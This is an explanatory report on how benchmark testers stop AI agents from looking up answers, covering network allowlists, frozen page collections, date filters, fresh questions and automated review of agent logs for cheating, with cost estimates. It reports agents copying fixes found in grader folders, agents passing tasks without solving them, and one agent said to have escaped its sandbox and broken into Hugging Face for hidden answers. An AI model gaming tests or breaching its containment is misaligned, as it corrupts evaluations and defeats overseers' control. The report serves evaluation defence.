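How much an allowlist blocks depends on its entries. *Permission Denied* uses a proxy that blocks all but 205 domains, but these include GitHub's main site, its API and its raw file host. That may suit a study of how agents work under security restrictions. But a tester who reused the list to test agents on old bugs would let them reach the pull requests that fixed those bugs, along with every fork on GitHub.

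Package registries are a less obvious case, since they can hold the fixed release unless the tester limits versions by date or excludes the project. Houlamy and colleagues add that an agent could store data on an allowed service for a later run to retrieve. Later runs could then get an answer found in an earlier one, even if no public page on that service contains it.

### Search tools on the provider's servers

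A search run by the model's provider never passes through the sandbox's proxy, so the locked protocol turns such tools off separately. The harness in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* likewise disables the web tools in Claude Code's settings and closes the network. It needs both because the settings do not restrict shell downloads, and closing the network does not stop searches run by the provider.

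SplitBench enforces this restriction outside the agent's scaffold. A relay server forwards the agent's requests to the provider and by default accepts only requests for ordinary model replies. It blocks hosted search and code execution. It also blocks file storage, because one run could use it to leave material for another run on the same account. The relay adds the account's credentials itself, so the agent never has a key it could use to request a search from the provider directly.

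### Answers in the image and in the model

No network rule removes an answer that is already in the sandbox. In one set of coding environments that *Avalon-M1* used, 519 of 2,698 tasks (19%) still had the finished implementation on another branch of the repository. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* describes an early version of its harness that put the grader's files in a folder the agent could read. While working on a bug in PHP, the agent found the developers' patch there and made the same edits.

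The harness can also reveal an answer through its own messages. Sixty environments in *Avalon-M1* returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often in feedback, data attached to tool results, or error messages. These messages are part of the test, so there is no reason to have a proxy block them.

A proxy also cannot block a fix that the model memorised in training. Houlamy and colleagues told agents to pass tasks without solving them. Of 307 completed attempts, 64 passed, including 12 that relied only on answers that were already public. The agents had either remembered these answers or found them online, so the count does not show how many came from memory.

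A betting task in *Avalon-M1* offers some evidence of memory. Agents bet on past cricket matches and won 61.8% of their bets, while a well-calibrated market would have won 57.5%. The developers consider this consistent with the model having seen the results in training, though it could also reflect skill or luck.

All these designs assume that the sandbox contains the agent. In July, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that an agent OpenAI was testing had left its isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to obtain hidden answers to the benchmark.

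### How many benchmarks close the network?

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (October 2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets for evaluating how well language models repair vulnerabilities and found that none enforced network-level isolation.

The finding is narrower than it sounds. Three of the 13 entries are collections of vulnerability data with no system for running code. Five come from research on older automatic repair tools, which do not search the web, so there was little reason to restrict web access. These collections become risky when somebody reuses them to test an agent with a shell.

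The other five are used with language models and handle the network differently. PatchAgent and Agentless restrict the model to a set of actions that excludes web access, which blocks the obvious routes without a network rule. SEC-bench uses Docker's default network, which permits outgoing connections. SWE-bench and its multilingual successor leave network access up to whoever runs the agent.

The survey covers the network rules that the benchmarks themselves enforce, but testers can add stricter ones. Epoch AI, for example, runs SWE-bench Verified with no network access. Two testers can therefore run the same SWE-bench tasks under very different network rules, and their scores are comparable only if both report their rules.

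## What can be done when the task needs the live web?

A tester who cuts off network access can no longer measure how well an agent searches the web. Instead, the tester can give the agent a stored copy of part of the web, restrict it to old pages, ask questions whose answers nobody has posted yet, or leave the web open and check afterwards what the agent read.

### A fixed collection of pages

With a frozen collection, the agent searches a stored set of pages through a search engine that the tester runs. It still has to choose its queries, pick results and combine what it finds, but it can't reach any page outside the set.

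Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built such a collection for BrowseComp. The original dataset contains only questions and answers, so they gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. Only 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. The others were dropped because o3 returned no usable evidence, a page would not download, or the students could not confirm a complete chain of evidence.

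Searching would be too easy if the collection held only supporting pages, so the researchers added distractors. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, ran these through Google, and stored up to 100 results per query. The finished collection has 100,195 documents.

The table shows the percentage of questions that four models answered correctly with each of two search engines. BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the query, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a language model to compare meanings.

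| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |

A later version of *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search. A frozen collection can therefore give a higher or lower score than the live web, depending on the engine used to search it. Scores on the same collection are comparable only if the agents used the same engine.

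The collection contains the necessary evidence. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the supporting pages, so most of its difficulty was in finding them. Part of that difficulty came from the harness, which showed only the opening of each search result to save money. Adding a tool for reading whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score from 35.4% to 43.6%.

The distractors came from Google searches made after BrowseComp's release, so they could include a page that quotes one of its questions. But a tester can check every document in a fixed collection, and no new copy can appear there later. Checking 830 questions against 100,195 documents takes about 83 million comparisons, or about 83 seconds at the speed in Leskovec's example.

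The main loss is realism, because the web is vastly larger and few of its pages have anything to do with the test. To see whether size matters, the researchers added millions of other web pages, which made the collection nearly 100 times larger (they report ten). The score of Qwen3-32B with the better search engine fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They conclude that the small collection still ranks agents and search engines reliably. But they tried the larger one with only two weak agents, which had averaged fewer than two searches per question on the original collection, so the result is weak evidence about agents that search dozens of times.

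*CORE* (2026) tests agents on two collections that weren't built around the questions. The first has 6.08 million Wikipedia articles from a snapshot dated 1 November 2023, with 232 questions derived from BrowseComp. The snapshot is older than BrowseComp, so it can't contain a copy of the benchmark. The second is ClimbMix, an existing web collection of 400 billion tokens (word pieces), used with only those BrowseComp-Plus questions for which it has evidence for every step of the reasoning. Using either collection is closer to ordinary searching, but it can only test questions that the collection covers.

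### An archive for open-ended research

Some research tasks, such as compiling a dataset or gathering evidence on a topic, have no short answer. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) collected 89 tasks of eight types in *Deep Research Bench* and stored a separate set of web pages for each. The median set has about 10,000 pages for tasks that check a claim and 111,000 for tasks that gather evidence. They report that agents perform about as well with these stored pages as with the live web.

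About a quarter of the tasks ask the agent to reproduce published research, such as Epoch AI's data on AI models. The harness uses a blocklist to block the original source. Another page could still repeat the result, but the tester can search the whole archive for such pages before any agent starts. On the live web, a new article could quote the result the day after the search.

Evaluators can't use an archive to test whether an agent finds this morning's news, and a stored page can't return results when the agent types a new query into a site's search box.

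Frozen pages may also be worse for training. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared agents with seven billion parameters and found that those trained on static or simulated web data consistently did worse than those trained on the live web. But different teams built these agents, so web access may not explain the whole difference.

### Searching only older pages

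A date limit keeps far more of the web available than a frozen collection does. Han and colleagues tried a limit set to the day before each benchmark's release, but Perplexity's filter could let through pages without a recorded date.

Even a page with a date can contain information from after that date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested date limits with 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. They set the limit to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question through Google, then did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of them. A language model judged whether each page revealed anything from after the limit.

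| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The later information got in by four routes:

- *Updated pages.* A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- *Links to other articles.* A 2016 article was clean, but a box beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
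- *Wrong dates.* A page marked as last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- *Missing events.* A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives another example of a wrong date. The first result of a search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, was a misdated page that contained later information.

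The leak figures for questions may be too high, because one wrongly flagged page among 100 is enough to count a question as leaked. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean pages, it would flag about 39% of questions with no leaked pages. El Lahib and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people on 76% of 134 pages, but that sample deliberately included many leaks, so it doesn't give the error rate on ordinary pages.

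A forecasting experiment on 93 yes-or-no questions provides separate evidence that the leaks matter. For each question, the judge had found at least one page with the answer. The experiment measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages the judge considered clean, and 0.108 with pages containing strong or direct leaks. On these questions, searching helped only when it brought in later information.

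A date limit has the same weakness for old software bugs. The original bug report predates the fix, but someone may later have added a comment linking to the fix, and the search engine may still treat the page as old.

Older date limits leak more, since pages have had longer to change. About 46% of the pages contained information from after a 2021 limit, compared with 27% to 28% for a 2025 limit. Date limits are therefore weakest for old benchmarks, which are also likely to have the most copies online.

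El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen snapshots with a reliable capture time, though they didn't test any. A page stored before an event can't contain information from after it, whatever date the page displays. FutureSearch, the company behind Deep Research Bench, uses this approach in Bench to the Future 3, which has 2,386 forecasting questions with known outcomes and a frozen set of web pages. Epoch AI says this prevents agents from looking up the answers.

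The order of search results can still reveal information about the answer. According to El Lahib and colleagues, an earlier version of the system ranked its stored pages with live Google search. If an unknown candidate has since won an election, Google may now rank old pages about that candidate higher. The tester can avoid this by running a search engine that uses only the stored pages.

### Questions about recent events

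None of these methods stops a model from remembering an answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured this by taking away the search tools. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts, from memory or by a good guess.

The researchers also tested whether agents use search to discover answers or to confirm what they already suspect. They removed every supporting page from the BrowseComp-Plus collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models that had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions without tools answered only 6.2% when given this stripped collection to search. In a separate analysis of ordinary searches, more than half of the agents' queries used key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result.

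*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents mostly guess first and then look for confirmation. The query analysis supports this, but the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% may have another cause. The instructions for the test without tools told the model to make its best guess when uncertain, while the standard search instructions told it to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that found no evidence may therefore have withheld a correct guess.

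To make a model's memory less useful, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depended on a fact from the previous 90 days. They drew events from six regularly updated sources covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. They left out famous events, which a model might learn about quickly, and facts that were still changing, such as a film's total earnings.

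Writers then built a multi-step question around each event. Other people checked the evidence and looked for older pages that would make the recent one unnecessary. Three more people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

Without search, every model got less than 2% of the new questions right. The table shows some of the scores with search, as the average percentage correct over four attempts.

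| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models tested but beat five of them on the new questions. The new questions don't seem harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's.

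*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drops to the loss of remembered knowledge. That probably explains part of them, but the size of the drop doesn't closely follow how much a model remembers. MiniMax M2.5 could answer about twice as many of the old questions without tools as GLM 5.1, yet its score fell slightly less. New questions also have no copies online for a model to find. In the Glasseek audit, blocking known copies lowered BrowseComp scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points, so the absence of copies could explain a few points of each drop.

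### How a new question ages

When a question is first written, its answer is only on the pages that report the underlying fact. Publishing the benchmark puts the question and answer together, and copies can then spread as they did for older benchmarks. Later models may also have the fact, or the question itself, in their training data. *LiveBrowseComp* has already begun to age this way, because its dataset is on Hugging Face and the paper prints a few questions with their answers.

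Replacing the questions regularly gives the answers less time to spread, but it makes scores from different editions harder to compare because the questions differ. If one model was tested on the spring edition and a newer one on the autumn edition, running both on the autumn edition makes their scores comparable, as long as the older model is still available. Running both on the spring edition gives the newer model an advantage, because those answers have had longer to spread.

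Some forecasting tests ask about events that haven't happened yet, so there is no answer to find. *OracleProto* (2026) names ForecastBench and FutureX as examples. The tester has to wait for the outcome, and the test measures prediction more than search. Once the events have happened, newer models may already know the outcomes, according to the documentation for a collection of past FutureX questions. *OracleProto* notes that Bench to the Future changes which questions are eligible as models' knowledge becomes more recent.

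### Keeping questions private

A tester can also slow this ageing by not publishing the questions. Bosse and colleagues print only eight sample tasks from Deep Research Bench. CVE-Bench tests the ability to exploit software flaws, and CAISI uses a non-public version of it that includes some private tasks. Wang and colleagues recommend private or automatically generated tests, along with data agreements that forbid sharing the questions.

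Keeping a test private can't hide an upstream fix. The questions don't stay entirely secret either, because the tester has to send them to the model's provider and the agent may type parts of them into a search engine. Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair and the answers correct. Publishing a sample helps only if it resembles the rest of the test.

### Reading the trajectories

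If the agent has to use the live web, the tester can block the known copies and then read the trajectories to see what got through. Han and colleagues recommend several such layers because each one misses something.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the agency automated transcript review. Several language models receive the trajectory, the grade, the intended solution, and a list of forbidden behaviours with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model rates its confidence that a violation occurred from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. CAISI reported detections with an average rating of at least 5, and people confirmed every case in which cheating had led to a successful solution.

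The reviewers were more reliable when they knew the intended solution, particularly on hacking exercises, where they had often mistaken legitimate solutions for cheating. While developing the tool, CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much and remove the false alarms by hand. It also suggests, as one option, flagging every successful solution that differs from the intended one. This can expose an agent that tricks the grader, but it would miss a copied upstream fix, which matches the intended solution exactly. To catch copied answers, the reviewer has to check where the agent got the solution.

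Reviewers can't judge what an incomplete log leaves out. They can also overlook a paraphrased answer or mistake a copied answer for an ordinary source.

Comparing two independent reviews gives a rough estimate of how many leaks both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 real leaks and the second finds 15, including 12 of those 20. The second reviewer has then found 60% of the first's leaks. If it also found 60% of all leaks, there are about 25 in total. The two reviews together found 23, so they missed about two. But language models tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

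### Deciding in advance what happens to a flagged answer

Once the reviewers confirm a leak, the tester can mark the answer wrong, exclude the question, or rerun it with the source blocked. Suppose an agent answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, and 20 of those answers came from leaks. In a rerun, it gets 12 of the 20 right.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the flagged answers | 400 of 500 | 80.0% |
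| Mark them wrong | 380 of 500 | 76.0% |
| Leave the questions out | 380 of 480 | 79.2% |
| Run them again | 392 of 500 | 78.4% |

The three corrections differ by up to 3.2 points, which can be more than the gap between two leading models. A tester who chooses among them after seeing the results can favour one model, even unintentionally. The same applies to the definition of a leak and to how confident a reviewer must be for a flag to count. For example, if the tester hasn't decided beforehand whether an encyclopedia article that quotes the question is a legitimate source, the decision may depend on whose score it would lower.

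The tester needs rules for reruns. If the tester reruns even the questions that the agent got wrong after finding a leak, the agent gets a second chance at those questions but not at the others it got wrong. The tester also has to decide how many reruns to allow if the agent finds another leaked copy each time.

The agent should also be told the rules. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs for Cybench. Its CVE-Bench instructions were too strict, forbidding any additional information about the vulnerability even though human researchers would normally download the program's source code. After CAISI rewrote both sets of instructions, its reviewers raised fewer false alarms. CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs by hand if violations are rare, and having an automatic judge mark those runs as failures if violations are common.

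### Publishing the blocklist and the logs

Outsiders can assess a score earned with live web access only if they know what the agent could reach. Han and colleagues recommend publishing the filters, the review method and the score after any corrections. Publishing complete trajectories is even more useful, because other people can search them for leaks that nobody knew about at the time. SWE-bench stores the logs of the agents on its leaderboard, so people could check earlier results after the version-history leak was discovered.

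Publication also has risks, because trajectories can spread answers and a detailed blocklist shows where to find more copies. An agent that reads the list may be able to open those pages in another tester's harness that doesn't block them. CAISI suggests making solution files available only on request, and a tester could do the same with the trajectories and the most specific blocklist entries. To protect a private test, CAISI recommends releasing the trajectories for only a representative subset of tasks.

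## What does each defence cost over hundreds of tasks?

A defence can take work to set up for each task, need upkeep as new copies of the answers appear, add time and expense to each run, break or distort valid tasks, and require the tester to review trajectories afterwards. A blocklist hardly slows a run, but somebody has to write and update it. Closing the network removes the need to list copies, but it makes some tasks impossible to grade.

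### Setup and upkeep

*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work on problems from recent machine-learning papers, has a careful blocklist of 160 addresses for five papers, or 29 to 34 per paper. Of the 160, 57 are on arXiv, 31 are mirrors and archives, and only 16 are on GitHub. At the same rate, 642 tasks would need about 20,500 addresses.

Much of that work is unnecessary when tasks share a source. The public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from only 11 repositories, so a tester can cover the main addresses with 11 lists, but copies of the fixes in blog posts or Linux patches still differ from bug to bug. PaperBench needed a separate list for each paper because each has its own code and replications.

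Frozen collections also take a lot of work per question. BrowseComp-Plus needed more than 400 hours of students' time for the 830 questions it kept, or about 29 minutes each.

A network rule applies to every task at once. Jain describes Cursor's registry proxy but doesn't say how many hours it took to build, so any figure for that work would be an assumption. Dan and colleagues spent 404 engineer hours checking and repairing tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2, but that work didn't involve network control, so the figure can't be used to estimate the time needed to build a proxy.

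A blocklist needs a new entry for every new copy of a fix, while an allowlist mainly needs updating when a dependency moves to another site.

### What isolation adds to each run

In SWE-Bench Pro V2, model time cost an average of $2.90 per task with Claude Code, $2.30 with GPT-6 Astra and $3 with Gemini. Closing the network and grading again in a clean container costs very little by comparison.

In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran the SWE-Bench Pro grader 5,997 times in 94 container-hours, or about 56 seconds per run. Liu and colleagues found in September 2026 that commercial services charged between $0.20 and $0.84 an hour to rent a sandbox with roughly four processors and 16 GB of memory. At that speed and those prices, one extra grading run costs between 0.3 and 1.3 cents.

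A faulty proxy can also make runs fail, and these failures are easy to mistake for ordinary sandbox errors. Liu and colleagues found that about 0.13% and 0.14% of rollouts ended in a sandbox error in two training runs, but 7.7% did in a third. They did not establish the cause. Since the normal rate can vary this much, a tester should measure it before and after adding a network rule.

### Tasks lost when the network closes

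*Arctic-SWE* dropped nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 1.8% of the benchmark. Four come from Requests, four from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from Matplotlib. Their tests send files to a public test server, post to a paste site or check whether links work. Dropping them therefore mostly removes tasks from software whose job involves the network, so the remaining benchmark tests that kind of work less.

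If a tester kept the nine tasks and counted them as failures, no agent could score above 98.2%, and the best models already score about 97%. Liu and colleagues identified the nine as tasks that agents had solved with the network open but that timed out on every offline attempt. They kept a task that timed out in both settings, since its tests were just slow.

SWE-Bench Pro has a different problem, because some of its Go projects download libraries while the tests run. Ding and colleagues tried the benchmark's offline option on 120 tasks and found one where the missing network alone made the reference fix fail. In a follow-up on 63 more Go tasks, the reference fix failed offline on four. They had also set aside 11 tasks whose fix changes a Go dependency, and the reference fix failed offline on eight of those. In total, going offline breaks the reference fix on at least 13 of the 731 public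 tasks, also 1.8%.

A tester who kept the network closed during grading could lose up to 32 of the 642 tasks (5%) in SWE-Bench Pro V2, because those tasks' tests download dependencies. Dan and colleagues lose none because they reopen the network for grading. Liu and colleagues kept all 731 tasks of the original SWE-Bench Pro by providing a package proxy during grading. Testers can therefore avoid most of the loss by letting the grader download packages.

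Some benchmarks need the network while the agent is working too. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* turned off internet access for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but left it on for Terminal-Bench 2, whose command-line tasks require it.

### Correct solutions that an offline grader rejects

An offline grader can also fail a correct solution. To make a task work without a network, the tester might store only the libraries that the reference fix uses. If an agent fixes the bug with a different version of a library, the grader can't download that version and the build fails.

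Ding and colleagues ran the benchmark's offline option on solutions that the ordinary grader had already accepted. It rejected none of the 59 Go solutions whose grading conditions it changed. With a sample of that size, the true rejection rate could still be almost 5%, even if the solutions are independent. The study also included 222 solutions in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, but the option didn't change their grading conditions, so they provide no evidence about its effect.

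The result was worse when Ding and colleagues built a library cache from the reference fix. On tasks where the fix changes a Go dependency, the grader rejected six of 15 accepted solutions. In one task from the Go project Flipt, three models had each added a small library for comparing version numbers, but the cache contained neither of the versions they used. All six solutions passed once the grader had the libraries they needed. The researchers chose these tasks because the problem was likely to occur there, so the 40% rejection rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

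The remedy is to give the grader each solution's own dependencies, except the project under repair, because later versions of it could contain the fix. The tester then has to run a package mirror for grading. Without one, the grader may mark correct solutions wrong. This does more harm in training than in a test, because the model gets no reward for a correct solution and learns to avoid it.

### What it costs to review a trajectory

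A plain text search of the logs, as in PaperBench, is the cheapest review because it costs almost nothing to run and people read only the matches. A language model can recognise leaks that aren't on any list, but the tester pays for every token it reads.

*ResearchGym* used GPT-5 to inspect 48 runs, six of them artificial test cases. This took 48.8 million input tokens and cost $28.20, or $0.59 and about seven minutes per run. People confirmed all 15 runs it flagged as suspicious, but it may have missed others. It was instructed to look for invented results and grader tampering, so its accuracy at detecting copied answers could differ.

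Reviews can be far cheaper if the model reads less. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) presents a tool that cost about half a cent per trajectory with GPT-5-mini. It never gave the model more than about 16,300 tokens, although the longest trajectory had 360,899 characters, or roughly 90,000 tokens. A shortened trajectory may be enough to judge why an agent failed, but the part left out could contain the page the agent copied the answer from.

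A tester can also analyse a whole set of trajectories for recurring patterns. *Insights Generator* (2026) compared five systems that do this, with average costs from $5 to $44 per analysis. This might reveal a type of leak that the tester had not thought of, but the tester would still need a verdict on each run to correct a score.

The table shows the estimated cost of one full review by four models. The estimates use the prices listed in *TraceBench* (August 2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults from measurements over time. They assume 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens per trajectory.

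| Reviewing model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One trajectory | 642 trajectories | 60,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $0.65 | $417 | $39,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | $0.63 | $401 | $37,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $12 | $0.26 | $167 | $15,600 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 / $1.20 | $0.04 | $23 | $2,160 |

Newer models may cost more or less, and reviewing long runs can take many more tokens. In *ResearchGym*, runs lasted up to 24 hours and each review used about a million input tokens. Reviewing a trajectory of that length with GPT-5.5 would cost over $5 at full price.

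A second review by the same model is cheaper because providers charge less for text that the model has just processed. GPT-5.5's cached input costs $0.50 per million tokens, so a second pass would cost $0.20 instead of $0.65. A review by a different model is charged at that model's full price.

### A budget for 642 evaluation tasks

The following budget uses the size of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The assumptions are:

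- Writing a blocklist takes 20 minutes per task, and checking it for new copies takes five minutes per task every three months.
- Building a shared network rule takes 16 hours. One task in 20 then needs half an hour of attention because its build or tests fail under the rule.
- To test the rule, the harness grades the reference fix three times and an empty patch three times for every task, at 56 seconds per run.
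- GPT-5.5 reviews every trajectory at the cost in the previous table. It flags 5% of them, and a person spends ten minutes on each flag.

| Item | How often | Staff hours | Computing or model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing blocklists | once | 214 | none |
| Updating blocklists | every year | 214 | none |
| Building and fixing the network rule | once | 32 | none |
| Testing the rule on all images | after each change | none | $12 to $50 |
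| Automatic review | every evaluation | none | $417 |
| Checking flagged runs | every evaluation | 5 | none |
| Running the agent | every evaluation | none | $1,477 to $1,926 |

Starace and colleagues used a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour for expert graders. At that rate, writing the blocklists costs $21,400, over ten times as much as running an agent once. The network rule costs $3,200. Even if the basic rule took 160 hours to build instead of 16, it would still take less work than the blocklists.

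The result depends on the 20-minute figure. If the tester instead spent four hours on each of the 11 repositories, the lists would take 44 hours, not much more than the network rule. They would still need updating and miss unlisted copies, but for a benchmark built from a few projects, the time needed to write the lists isn't the strongest argument against them.

The setup cost per evaluation also falls as more evaluations share it. Dan and colleagues tested 11 systems in their main comparison. Spread over 11 evaluations, the blocklists cost about $1,950 per evaluation and the network rule about $290. Reviewing the trajectories costs about $950 every time, including staff hours. If the agent looked up answers as often as Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's audit, the reviewer would flag 366 runs instead of 32, and checking them would take 61 hours. Blocking most leaks beforehand therefore makes review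 cheaper too.

The token cost of review matters less for expensive benchmarks. Starace and colleagues estimated that grading one PaperBench submission with a model cost about $66, so a $0.65 review would add about 1% to that cost.

### A budget for training

*Arctic-SWE* trains on 7,500 tasks with eight rollouts each, so the first pass produces 60,000 trajectories. Later passes are smaller because training drops a task once all eight of its rollouts solve it.

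A person would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, to read 60,000 trajectories at ten minutes each. Writing a blocklist for each task would take 2,500 hours at 20 minutes per task. Automatic review costs between $2,160 and $39,000 per pass at the prices above. For comparison, Liu and colleagues calculate that renting 252 sandboxes for a 70-hour training run costs between $1,709 and $14,718.

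Reviews need not slow training much if they run in parallel. At seven minutes per review, the tester would need about 100 reviews running at once to finish 60,000 in 70 hours. Each update in that 500-step run took about 8.4 minutes, so a seven-minute review would delay a rollout by about one update. Liu and colleagues' main setup accepts rollouts that are up to eight updates old.

The reviewer's mistakes are harder to deal with. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts, checking those flags at ten minutes each takes up to 100 hours. Rollouts with leaks that it misses still earn a reward.

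Prevention therefore has to be automatic. Testing the network rule on 7,500 images, with six grading runs each, takes about 705 container-hours and costs $141 to $589. The developer can drop any task that fails. Liu and colleagues had already rejected 13,599 of their 21,099 candidate tasks for other reasons, so losing another 2% to 5% of the remaining 7,500 would hardly matter, but dropping the same share of tasks from an evaluation changes what the score measures.

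If cleaning a repository's history takes 30 seconds, doing it in every sandbox takes 500 hours over 60,000 rollouts. Doing it once per image takes about 63 hours.

People can still read a sample. If they read 300 randomly chosen trajectories, which takes 50 hours, and find no leak, the true rate is probably below 1%. But a rate just under 1% would mean almost 600 leaked rollouts per pass. Since a leak can spread during training, it's better to draw the sample from the whole run than only from the beginning.

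### The defences side by side

The table combines the documented figures with the assumptions above. Costs per run exclude the agent's own model use. None of the defences removes answers that the model has memorised.

| Defence | Work per task | Cost per run | Tasks lost or distorted | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL filter | 20 minutes (assumed), plus upkeep; less if tasks share a repository | almost nothing | few with narrow rules; more if the list blocks a whole code host | every copy that is not on the list |
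| Content matching | little, because the harness already has the answers; the filter itself needs tuning | almost nothing for word matching; model prices if a model reads the pages | up to 4% of tasks lose a harmless page, at 0.1% false alarms and 40 pages per task | paraphrases, translations, images and searches run by the model's provider |
| Registry-only proxy | none for most tasks once the shared rule works; more for version limits | almost nothing | tasks that need other sites | releases that contain the fix, and answers left in the image |
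| Endpoint-only network | installing all dependencies beforehand | 0.3 to 1.3 cents for a second grading in a clean container | 1.8% of SWE-bench Verified if grading is offline too; none in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which reopens the network for grading | answers left in the image |
| Frozen collection | about 29 minutes per question in BrowseComp-Plus | running a private search engine | 34% of BrowseComp's questions, in BrowseComp-Plus | copies already in the collection |
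| Trajectory review | none, apart from shared instructions for the reviewer | $0.04 to $0.65 for a model, plus ten minutes of staff time per flag | none, unless the tester discards flagged tasks | leaks that the reviewer misses or the log does not show |
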